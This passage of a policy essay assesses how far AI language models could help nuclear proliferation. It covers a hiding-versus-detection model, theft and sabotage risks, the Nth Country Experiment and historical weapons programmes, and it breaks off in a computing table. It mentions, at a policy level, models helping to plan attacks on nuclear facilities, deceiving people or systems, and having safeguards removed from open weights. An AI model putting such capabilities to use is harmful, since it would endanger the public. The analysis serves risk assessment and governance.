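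Allison and Herzog reason from the fact that language models are general-purpose products. Customers already pay for models that are good at mathematics, programming and science, so companies will improve these skills without a commercial reason to build a weapons assistant. The improvements may also help a weapons programme, whether or not the developer wants them to. Allison and Herzog support their forecast with the speed of recent progress. In 2023, models performed like undergraduates on some standard tests, and in 2025 they were showing specialised scientific and engineering skills.

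Progress since then has strengthened this argument's claims about reasoning and software, but the inference that models with those abilities could replace a team is less secure. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that the models' expertise was often narrow, that the models could be less reliable than human researchers, and that people still had to review complex, high-stakes work. They did not compare staff who had a model with staff who didn't. Their formal model of the race between hiding and detecting weapons programmes assumes rapid technical progress, so it isn't evidence for that progress.

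AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes AI as one of several factors, along with more physics PhDs, that could make it easier for countries to acquire nuclear weapons. The comparison is meant to be reassuring, since governments don't regulate degrees as they regulate weapons. Taken literally, it is less reassuring, because a physicist takes years to train and a novice would gain a great deal from having one always available. But many countries have plenty of physicists and no nuclear weapons.

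#### Montgomery's objection

The main objection that Allison and Herzog cite comes from an earlier essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery. He doubts that new technologies will greatly change how many countries get the bomb. He distinguishes getting access to a technology from using it and from fitting it into an existing programme. A country may fail at the later stages because it lacks tacit knowledge, suitable industry, money or competent management. Other governments may also respond with export controls, better monitoring or sabotage.

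Montgomery's main example is the network run by A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole European plans for uranium enrichment equipment and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they came without the designers' reasons for their choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for a group of home-grown programmes. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Intelligence agencies could also track the network's shipments.

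Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from the equipment in such cases because ordinary people and businesses already use it, so a state probably has citizens who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations. The reply is persuasive about learning to use AI, since a chatbot is far easier to use than a factory. But it doesn't explain how a country would acquire the industry or management that Khan's customers lacked. The drone racers already knew how to fly drones, but using a chatbot doesn't give people experience in making weapons.

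A model might also have helped Khan's customers, who had documents but no designers to ask. Tailored guidance should be most useful in that situation. A sufficiently capable model might have explained an unfamiliar design choice or detected a missing page. Its accuracy would have depended on how much of the designers' reasoning it could reconstruct from general engineering knowledge. It could not have supplied trained technicians or a reliable source of parts.

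Montgomery expects new technologies to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because governments respond to them. That conclusion is also not about marginal uplift, because a model could give one group substantial help and still have little effect on the number of nuclear-armed states. He wrote about states rather than novices, treated AI mainly as a tool for detecting weapons programmes, and did not discuss language models.

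His point about organisations still applies, but differently to governments and novices. Bajema and Zarka note that AI specialists and weapon scientists rarely work in the same teams, and that bureaucratic habits can hinder cooperation between them. This would slow a government trying to build its own specialised system. A novice using an ordinary chatbot doesn't need to coordinate departments, but lacks the laboratory, suppliers and colleagues needed to act on the advice.

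## The case that the danger lies in obtaining material and hiding a programme

A third group of analysts accepts that fissile material is the main barrier and asks whether AI could weaken it. In the earlier worked example, weakening it would raise the 1 in 1,000 chance of getting material, which sceptics usually treat as fixed. These analysts worry that AI might help terrorist groups steal material, or help states that can make their own hide the work from inspectors and intelligence agencies until a weapon is ready. Someone who thinks chatbots add nothing to the open literature on weapon design could still share both concerns.

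### Theft and sabotage

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) brought together AI developers and nuclear security experts, who had had little contact with each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes online meetings in July and October and further consultations with experts from both fields. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed in December. According to VCDNP, the panel's speakers came from the Forum, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), INTERPOL and an Austrian research institute.

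The nuclear experts consistently ranked two outcomes as the worst: the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a weapon, and sabotage of a nuclear facility that released enough radiation to cause severe harm. The bottleneck argument doesn't apply to sabotage, because a saboteur needs neither fissile material nor a weapon design. But sabotage has little to do with how much a model adds to the literature on weapons.

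Besides secrecy, Case Lackner and Kara give another reason for leaving weapon design aside. They think a non-state group probably couldn't build a modern weapon but might be able to build a crude one from information that is already public. If they are right, guarding nuclear material protects against the crude weapon regardless of what the group learns or where.

The participants named three AI capabilities that might weaken security: combining public information about facilities, helping to plan attacks, and deceiving people or computer systems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that all three also matter for other critical infrastructure. Most participants expected models to help mainly with information and planning, and to speed up familiar kinds of attack more than create new ones.

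The first capability is synthesising information from the nuclear industry's large public record, the same skill that worries people about weapon design. But some of the experts pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, and they were unsure how much the newest models add.

Like the bottleneck claim, these are expert opinions, not measurements. The Forum paid for the workshops, and Kara works for the Forum, so the Forum's summary and the Vienna report are not independent accounts. There may be more evidence that is not public. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that publications on this subject can be hazardous, and that the Forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

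The experts met before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview over its hacking abilities, so their views on cyberattacks may already be out of date. Better hacking tools make digital defences more important, but a thief would still have to get the material out of a guarded building.

### Layers of protection

Nuclear sites rely on several independent barriers, so that no single failure gives an intruder access. Some barriers detect intruders, and others delay them so that guards have time to respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has to get past four barriers and has a 1 in 10 chance at each. The chance of getting past all four is 1 in 10,000. Doubling the chance at one barrier raises the overall chance to 2 in 10,000, and doubling it at all four raises it to 16 in 10,000.

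Layering therefore limits the value of a tool that helps with only one barrier. A general-purpose model is more worrying because it might help with several. But better information helps more with some barriers than others. Case Lackner and Kara expect that an attacker would still need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk facilities. If a model doubled the chances at two of the four barriers and did not affect the others, the overall chance of success would quadruple to 4 in 10,000.

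The calculation is too optimistic if the barriers are not independent. Case Lackner and Kara recommend that planners study safety, physical security and computer security together, because one fault can affect several systems at once. The Forum adds that protection depends partly on keeping details of a site's security from potential attackers. If a model could infer some of those details from public documents, it would weaken the secrecy that supports the barriers, even though the barriers themselves would remain.

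Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear sector will have to do most of the work of reducing this risk. AI developers can't anticipate the circumstances of every facility, and users can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. A stronger barrier at a facility works whichever model an attacker uses, and even if they use none. Publishing less about facilities might also help, although people who live near a reactor have good reasons to want that information.

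### Hiding a state programme

States that can produce fissile material don't have to steal it, but they may have to hide the production. Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors concentrate on this stage because enriching uranium or separating plutonium requires large facilities or produces detectable emissions, whereas a state can design and assemble weapons in small laboratories. Producing the material is therefore the main obstacle for a state, and detecting that production gives others the best warning of a weapons programme.

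To explore how AI might change this, Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of a race between technologies that help states pursue weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. Their Relative Advantage Index is a simple subtraction:

index = the proliferator's ability to hide − the detectors' ability to see

They set the two abilities at 20 and 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30. A negative value means the detectors are ahead. Nobody has measured either ability, and the numbers are points on an invented scale, chosen to reflect a general view that detectors have a substantial lead.

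#### How each side grows

The ability to hide follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and then levelling off towards a ceiling of 120. Commercial demand drives this growth, and Allison and Herzog consider three speeds for it:

- In the Limited AI scenario, the early growth rate corresponds to doubling every three years, similar to the spread of technologies such as 3D printing.
- In the Disruptive AI scenario, it corresponds to doubling every 25 months, based on progress in computer chips and the time between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3.
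- In the Transformative AI scenario, it corresponds to doubling every seven months, the pace at which some AI capabilities were growing in 2025.

Detection improves in jumps, because governments have tended to invest after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to broader inspection powers. In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, reaching 59. Allison and Herzog also consider a "moonshot", a large early investment that adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, bringing detection to 82. Each point of advantage then has a greater effect on the chance of finding a programme.

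A formula turns the index into the chance of detection. Detection is almost certain at the starting value of −30 and roughly as likely as not when the two sides are level. The chance never falls below 10%, since even a well-hidden programme might be discovered.

Allison and Herzog's model also assumes that states attempt secret programmes at a rate of 5% a year for the whole world, or 0.5% for each of about ten technically advanced states. In another version, states are opportunistic, and the rate can quadruple when hiding is far ahead of detection.

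#### What the scenarios produce

The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Large detection investment | Ordinary detection, opportunistic states | Large investment, opportunistic states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

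In the slowest scenario with ordinary detection, hiding overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. With the large investment, detection stays ahead for the full ten years, which nearly eliminates the risk. But its final lead is only about 2 points, and under the same equations hiding would overtake it about four months later. The 0.3% figure therefore depends heavily on when the simulation stops.

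In the fastest scenario, hiding moves ahead of detection after just over a year. The large investment delays this by only about four months, so it barely changes the result when states are not opportunistic. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection can contain moderate growth. If growth is very fast, they expect more benefit from controls on exports and AI models, or from reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. They find that bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size when growth is steep.

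#### How much the numbers can support

Allison and Herzog call the index a way to structure analysis and say it does not predict the future. The percentages follow from their assumptions, and in the fastest scenario the result depends mostly on the assumed rate of attempts. A rate of 5% a year gives an average of half an attempt per decade, and at least 10% of attempts are always detected. Without opportunism, the result therefore cannot exceed about 36%, which is close to the reported 33%.

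Allison and Herzog support their rate with a count of four secret programmes that other countries uncovered after 1991. That is about 11% a year, or 6% if they leave out two programmes that began earlier. The count omits any programme that nobody found. They have even less evidence for the opportunism settings, which they describe as "based on plausibility rather than precedent". Those settings raise the result in the fastest scenario from 33% to 76%.

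Some of the article's claims about how sensitive its results are don't match its equations. It reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. In the equations, risk is proportional to the chance of escaping detection, so this change would reduce the risk by only about 6%.

The growth rates are a more serious problem because they come from computer chips, 3D printing and general AI progress, none of which measures how well a state can hide an enrichment plant. Language models have continued to improve quickly since 2025, but secret plants have not necessarily become harder to find at the same speed.

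Allison and Herzog write that AI shortens design tasks quickly while material production and physics set hard limits. They assume these limits rather than simulating a plant making material, and represent them by the ceiling of 120. That ceiling is about twice the level that ordinary detection reaches, so the ability to hide can still get far ahead of detection. If physical limits held the ability to hide below 50, detection would stay ahead however capable AI became. The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the real limit lies, which the model can't determine.

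The index also combines very different kinds of help. Better design advice and a smaller enrichment plant both count towards the ability to hide a programme, but only the plant affects what inspectors mainly look for. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI might affect production, for example by advising on fuel-cycle facilities or, with advanced manufacturing, by helping states avoid controls on imported equipment. The experts surveyed by Bajema and Zarka thought AI might help states improve and troubleshoot enrichment, but expected the complexity of enrichment and a lack of data to limit the benefit. These possibilities matter more for detection than a chatbot's knowledge of weapon design.

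### AI and access on the detectors' side

Inspectors looking for a hidden programme can use AI too. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Software that picks out unusual images or records could let the same staff check more of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes support for verification among the lower-risk uses of AI that governments should prioritise.

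The best example comes from trade records and predates the newest models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot that used machine learning to search public data on millions of transactions. The pilot found previously unknown organisations that might be involved in risky nuclear trade. Its automated methods could save analysts hundreds of hours and help identify twice as many potentially high-risk organisations. These organisations were leads for investigators rather than confirmed smugglers, so the pilot showed that machine learning can improve a search, but not how many secret programmes it would reveal.

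Allison and Herzog worry that the agencies that look for secret programmes will adopt such tools too slowly. They have to test new methods, protect commercial secrets and respect national sovereignty, while a state hiding a programme can buy commercial technology. Diplomacy hasn't made up for this, as the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

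Even excellent software needs data, and some of the most important data come from on-site inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had not let the IAEA into the nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from that month. It can't establish the stockpile's present size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). The agency also doesn't know exactly where one underground enrichment site at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

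AI did not cause this loss of knowledge. A state can shut out inspectors for political reasons, and satellites or trade data can replace only part of what they would have seen. Arms Control Association's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of safeguards comes when inspectors can't reach a site or monitoring data stop arriving. In Allison and Herzog's scenarios, detection improves slowly or quickly but never gets worse. Iran's case suggests that detection can get worse, and a sudden 20-point fall in it would matter as much in their index as years of growth in the ability to hide.

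Detection doesn't stop a programme unless governments also act on it. North Korea built weapons even though other governments had discovered its nuclear activities. A state might also keep its programme secret and still fail to produce a weapon. The model counts every undetected attempt as a successful breakout, although it doesn't simulate whether the state makes enough material or completes a working device.

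### For whom design help would matter

Design help is useless to a terrorist group until it has stolen or bought material, so help with theft would matter more to it at first. Even with material, it might gain little from design help if Case Lackner and Kara are right about crude weapons.

Some advanced states face a similar obstacle. PIR Center's *“Nuclear Newcomers Club”* points out that South Korea has no uranium mines, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants, and that a 2015 agreement with the United States stands in the way of building the facilities it would need. South Korea has plenty of engineers, and an AI that helped them design faster would not supply the missing material. But a state has options that a terrorist group lacks, including building the plants and accepting the political consequences.

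For a state that is already producing material, design help brings a weapon sooner only if design would take longer than production. Suppose, for illustration, that production takes five years and design takes three, and the state does both at once. Cutting design to one year would save money and staff, but the state would still have to wait five years for the material. If design took seven years, cutting it to five would bring the weapon two years closer.

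Design help matters most to a state that already has enough material, because every month saved on the remaining work leaves other governments less time to respond. That work is also the part of a programme they find hardest to observe. If AI let a smaller team do it, fewer people would know about it, and intelligence agencies would have fewer chances to learn of it from a defector or an intercepted message.

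## What people have achieved with open literature alone

How much a language model adds depends on what people can do without one. The best-known evidence is the Nth Country Experiment, run from 1964 to 1967 by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The laboratory assigned young physicists with no weapons background to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The records support a narrower conclusion than the frequent claim that the experiment proved weapon design has no secrets left. Writers who have studied the records disagree about whether the design would have worked.

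### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s American analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to have nuclear weapons, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France became the fourth with its first test in 1960. Analysts then turned to the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of others would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records.

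The experiment tested whether a country with limited resources could produce a credible weapon design without classified information. Its rules required a weapon that, even in small numbers, would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in the spring of 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory, so Dobson and Selden finished the design. All three had recent doctorates in physics. Burkeman (2003) interviewed Dobson and Selden for *How two students built an A-bomb* and found that they had known very little about weapons. Before Selden got the job, Edward Teller, a leading figure in the development of the hydrogen bomb, spent an evening questioning him about weapon physics, and Selden went home discouraged because he couldn't answer.

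Popular accounts have misstated some of these facts. Burkeman's title calls the men students, and his article describes a US Army project. Burr's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003) points out that civilian scientists managed the laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) also calls the men students and credits the idea to Pentagon officials. The word "students" matters because a student is much closer to a novice than a physicist with a doctorate is.

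#### Isolation and support

The physicists could use only unclassified sources and had to avoid all contact with secret information. Their own work was still secret, because US law classifies information on nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The laboratory therefore had to give them security clearances to cover whatever they wrote.

They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression could have helped them unintentionally.

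The physicists had more than published literature to work with. They could use the laboratory's computers, get unclassified technical support and read unclassified reports in its library. They could also ask for tests. Burkeman writes that they described each test on paper and gave the description to a laboratory worker, who passed it to people with access to secret information. The results came back days later, and the physicists never knew whether they came from real tests or from calculations.

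The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design in April 1967. A State Department notice said the physicists had worked part-time, and the whole project took about three person-years.

They had two advantages over the scientists of the Manhattan Project. They could read everything published since 1945 on the relevant physics and engineering, and they knew a nuclear weapon was possible. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the bomb had gone off. But the wartime scientists had far more colleagues, including some of the best physicists in the world, and could do their own experiments.

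#### Whether the design would have worked

The physicists judged their design credible without a test. Dobson told Burkeman that Frank had taken them aside after their last presentation and said that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. Accounts based on such interviews usually treat it as settled that the design would have worked. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003), for instance, states without qualification that the experiment showed that the physicists could design a working bomb.

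The historian Alex Wellerstein is much less sure. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he noted that government reviewers had removed almost everything in the report that could settle the question. The surviving fragments include a critique by two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, who checked the design with computer programs that the physicists did not have. They disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and thought that confidence in the predicted size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the participants expected the weapon to perform as planned. He suspected that it would have been much weaker than the Hiroshima bomb, if it had worked at all, but called this a hunch.

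The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Frank's remark is about whether there would have been a big explosion, while the critique is about whether the physicists had good reason to trust their own numbers. A device can produce a large explosion that differs from the one its designers predicted. Frank was well placed to know, but the remark comes from Dobson's memory of a conversation more than 35 years earlier.

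#### What the 2025 release adds

In January 2025 the National Security Archive published more records, including a heavily censored report on the briefings that the physicists gave to officials until the summer of 1968. The report weakens Wellerstein's argument that only the participants believed in the design. In it, Frank said that just two facts about the experiment were unclassified: it had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. The State Department notice also called the design "workable". These official statements from the time carry more weight than a recollection. But the State Department was probably repeating what Livermore had told it, and neither document gives the evidence behind the verdict.

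According to the same report, someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, and Frank suggested that they could not. He said Livermore was selective in hiring physicists and stricter still with recent PhDs, who had to prove they could do independent research. He placed all three participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

The physicists consulted only unclassified publications, but the Department of Energy withheld their whole bibliography and all discussion of those sources. The reviewers evidently thought that knowing which public documents had proved useful would help someone. This counts against the simplest form of the redundancy argument.

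### What the experiment cannot show

The experiment had no comparison group, such as a second team given the same task with more help, less help or different training, so the result can't show how much any one resource contributed. It also involved only one team. Even if just one such team in twenty could produce a credible design, a single trial would have a one-in-twenty chance of success. If the official verdict was right, the experiment shows that success was possible, but it gives almost no idea how often similar teams would fail.

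Nobody built the device. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had fissile material, factories and laboratories. An appendix to their report estimated that plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The three person-years of design work were a very small expense by comparison. Selden told Burkeman that getting the material "drives the whole project".

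The support from Livermore probably made the task easier than it would have been for outsiders. Livermore had tested real weapons and could tell the physicists what a test would show, whereas outsiders would have had to do their own experiments or trust their own predictions. The physicists also recorded possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, so their isolation may have been imperfect. The government has deleted the details, so it is impossible to judge whether the leaks mattered.

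Other conditions made the task harder. A government in a hurry could have assigned a larger team, let its members consult experienced engineers and had them work full-time. The physicists also rejected a design they could have finished much sooner, partly because they found the harder problem more appealing. Eby and Germain remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The three person-years are therefore the effort one able team needed under unusual rules, not a minimum or maximum for the work.

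After the experiment, Dobson thought that terrorists with the right material and some luck could easily make a bomb. Selden said that many people exaggerate how easy the design is and that "there are thousands of ways to do it wrong", but he thought a terrorist group with a lot of resources and real technical skill could manage it. Wellerstein says the experiment is a poor guide to terrorism because terrorists could do terrible damage with a much smaller explosion than a country would want, and would have little reason to attempt such an ambitious design.

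### The Princeton undergraduate

John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student mentioned earlier, was closer to a novice. He was studying physics and engineering in 1976 when he took a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. He needed a good grade, so he collected public information about building an atomic bomb and turned it into a term paper. According to Lange's article *Rally 'Round the Cannon* in Princeton's alumni magazine, Dyson was enthusiastic and Phillips got an A. Dyson and Phillips then took the story to the press because they thought people had to hear about it to accept that there were no secrets left.

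Nobody built or tested Phillips's design, and the A it received in an arms control seminar was not a technical evaluation. Dyson's approval carries some weight because he was a very distinguished physicist, but Lange recalls months of argument on campus about whether the design would work. Wellerstein notes that critics raised the same objection to Phillips's design, the Livermore design, and one by Dimitri Rotow, another student of the 1970s. They said the designers had no good basis for confidence that the designs would behave as expected.

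The paper may not have relied on open literature alone either. In Lange's account, Phillips filled one gap with a shrewd guess. Phillips himself said he settled one important practical question by telephoning a manager at a chemical company, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly. If so, an expert supplied something Phillips had not found in print. A language model might now do the same, if it had the information and did not refuse. But a telephone call was evidently enough in 1976, so the case also shows how much help a confident student could get without AI.

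The story has also become more dramatic in retelling. Lange says that Pakistani and French callers asked for a copy of the paper and that Phillips politely refused, while in Time's version Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him. The case reliably shows only that an undergraduate at a leading university gathered enough public information to impress an eminent physicist. How near he came to a working design is unknown, and it would be a mistake to count him as a novice who succeeded.

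### Tacit knowledge

Both cases concern designs on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider tacit knowledge crucial, and it matters for building weapons as well as designing them. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, they compared this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which few riders could explain in words.

Some Manhattan Project physicists expected producing fissile material to be the hard part and the bomb itself to be simple. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

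The Soviet bomb project was a rough test of how much documents can help. In June 1945 the physicist and Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists were excellent, Stalin gave them top priority, and they set out only to copy the design. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also tried to copy the American bomb, but it too took longer than the original project and ended up with a noticeably different weapon.

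MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who insisted that computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers in 1995. Dennis writes that the national laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer.

He also gives an example from Livermore itself. When the government founded the laboratory in 1952, its designers were trained professionals with access to all of the written knowledge from Los Alamos, including secret documents that the Nth Country physicists would be denied twelve years later. The laboratory's first two weapon tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

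#### Replies to the argument

The Soviet and British delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. The four years cover the whole programme, so they don't measure how long the missing know-how would have delayed a country that already had fissile material.

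Another explanation for Livermore's early failures is that its designers, according to Dennis, wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and tried new materials and techniques. The failures show that documents and general ability were not enough for novel work, but they are weaker evidence about building a crude weapon by copying a proven approach.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they found nothing to rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, and they thought that South Africa had partly done so. Their argument therefore applies most strongly to the reliable, sophisticated weapons of established nuclear powers, and is less reassuring about a group that would accept a high risk of failure.

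The Nth Country Experiment is further evidence against the tacit knowledge argument, since its participants had no experienced colleagues to teach them and still produced a design that Frank called a success. Defenders of the argument can answer that the physicists never had to make anything. They can also cite the reviewers' complaint that the physicists had equations and published data but lacked the experience to know how far to trust their answers. Frank seems to have had some sympathy with this view. He told audiences that even stolen official blueprints might convey only some basic facts, and that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

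Dennis replies more generally that each new nuclear state recreated the know-how it lacked through trial and error, so a shortage of tacit knowledge is likely to cause early failures, delay and expense rather than stop a programme. He also argues that a task can come to require less tacit knowledge over time. His example is a standard method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that anyone with modest training can use.

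This last point matters most for language models, because if know-how can move from people into equipment, some of it might also move into software. But the DNA machines came from companies that had experts, could run the procedure thousands of times and could openly sell the result. A model can learn general engineering practice from public text, but the weapon designers' experience that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind is mostly secret, and much of it comes from tests that few countries have carried out. Ritchie (2023) follows their argument in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

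### State programmes that struggled

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that weapons programmes became slower even as more knowledge was published, which suggests that a lack of published knowledge was not the main obstacle. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Iran's outcome was still undecided when he wrote.

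The numbers are small, but the difference is probably not due to chance. If the six failures had been distributed at random among the sixteen finished projects, all six would have been in the later group only about 1% of the time. The cause is less clear. Export controls and inspections became stricter, but Hymans points out that they became formidable only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. He mainly blames management. Later programmes were mostly in countries with weak institutions, where leaders tried to drive scientists with threats and rewards instead of respecting their professional judgement.

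Iraq is his clearest example. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the engineer Mahdi Obeidi how long he needed to get an important uranium enrichment machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but, afraid to say so, answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive component cracked on its first test. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

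Outside interference explains less of this than many people assume. Hymans argues that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor prompted Saddam to start a dedicated weapons project, and that American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites in 1991. Inspectors later found large, well-equipped facilities, but Iraq's workforce was exhausted and divided. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing Hymans's book on the subject, similarly concluded from Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina that a programme is more likely to fail if its leaders don't organise it around specific and realistic goals.

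Libya bought everything the Khan network offered but couldn't assemble the equipment and make it work. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up the project in 2003, much of the equipment was still in its packing crates. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks even this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb development, because its scientists still had to learn how to build one.

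Hymans also cites North Korea. American intelligence agencies had assumed for years that it already had one or two nuclear weapons, but its first test, in 2006, largely failed. North Korea kept going and later tested far more powerful weapons, which shows that an authoritarian government can waste years and still succeed if it is prepared to accept the consequences. Bad management is therefore better evidence that a weapons program will be delayed than that it will never succeed.

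#### How countries acquired know-how

Countries with successful nuclear weapons programmes usually trained their own experts. According to Physics Today, they sent some of their first generation of nuclear scientists to foreign laboratories, often saying the training was for civilian energy, and brought them home to build the programme and teach others. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Countries rarely recruited foreigners for important work, and the feared exodus of Soviet weapon scientists to hostile states after 1991 never happened.

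One reason may be that a government without expertise struggles to recognise it in others. After the Second World War, the Argentine president Juan Perón put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and scientists around the world ridiculed the claim.

Training abroad gave scientists both explanations and practice, and the historical record doesn't show how much each contributed. A capable model can now provide many of the explanations, but not the practice. It also wouldn't have fixed Iraq's bad management, though it might make such management less damaging if, as Allison and Herzog expect, a programme could run with fewer specialists.

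### What this baseline means for uplift

The Nth Country Experiment supports sceptics' claim that models are redundant only if its official verdict is right. If it is, a model would have little chance to turn failure into success on a paper design for people like Dobson and Selden. It would mainly help them work faster, which would matter more to a group hurrying to use stolen material than to a state.

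A model might also increase the number of people who could do the work. Suppose a small country has eight physicists with doctorates, and only the best quarter could do what the Livermore team did. It would have two capable physicists, one fewer than took part at Livermore. If a model raised the next quarter to the same standard, the country would have four. A large country with hundreds of physicists would gain more people but probably benefit less, because it would already have enough.

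If the reviewers' doubts were justified, language models have more room to help, because even excellent physicists with access to a weapons laboratory's computers had failed to produce a design they could rely on. But the physicists mainly lacked a sound basis for trusting their predictions. A model would help to the extent that better reasoning and calculation could provide that basis, and much less if only measurements could.

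None of this gives a baseline for a novice. The Livermore physicists had spent years learning how to frame a problem, judge a source and notice an implausible answer before the three person-years began. A novice with the same library might make no useful progress, in which case a model that taught some of those skills could greatly improve on a very low starting point. It could also leave the novice with a more convincing design that still didn't work.

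## Whether cheap computing and public physics codes close the design calculation gap

A design calculation predicts how a proposed device would behave, and is separate from making or testing the device. Such calculations once required a national laboratory, and many people assume that a laptop is now enough. Allison and Herzog come close to this view. They write that only advanced nuclear states used to have simulation on powerful computers, that many relevant tools are now open source or sold commercially, and that simulation can increasingly replace work that once took great human effort or full-scale tests.

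Computers have become cheap, but a fast computer gives a trustworthy answer only if someone sets up the right problem, enters good data and can check the result. If these tasks are the real obstacles, cheap computing has changed less than people suppose, and a language model matters only as far as it helps with them.

### Computing power since the 1940s

The first "computers" at Los Alamos were people, many of them the wives of scientists or members of the Women's Army Corps, who worked on mechanical calculators. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020) reports that the first major weapon simulation on punched-card machines took three months, but the physicist Richard Feynman then reorganised the work and cut the time to less than three weeks. It also reports that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could finish in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours.

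The table compares later machines with a good laptop, which performs very roughly a trillion calculations a second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Computer | Calculations per second | Compared with a 2026 laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a mechanical calculator, 1940s | Less than 1 | At least 12 orders of magnitude slower |
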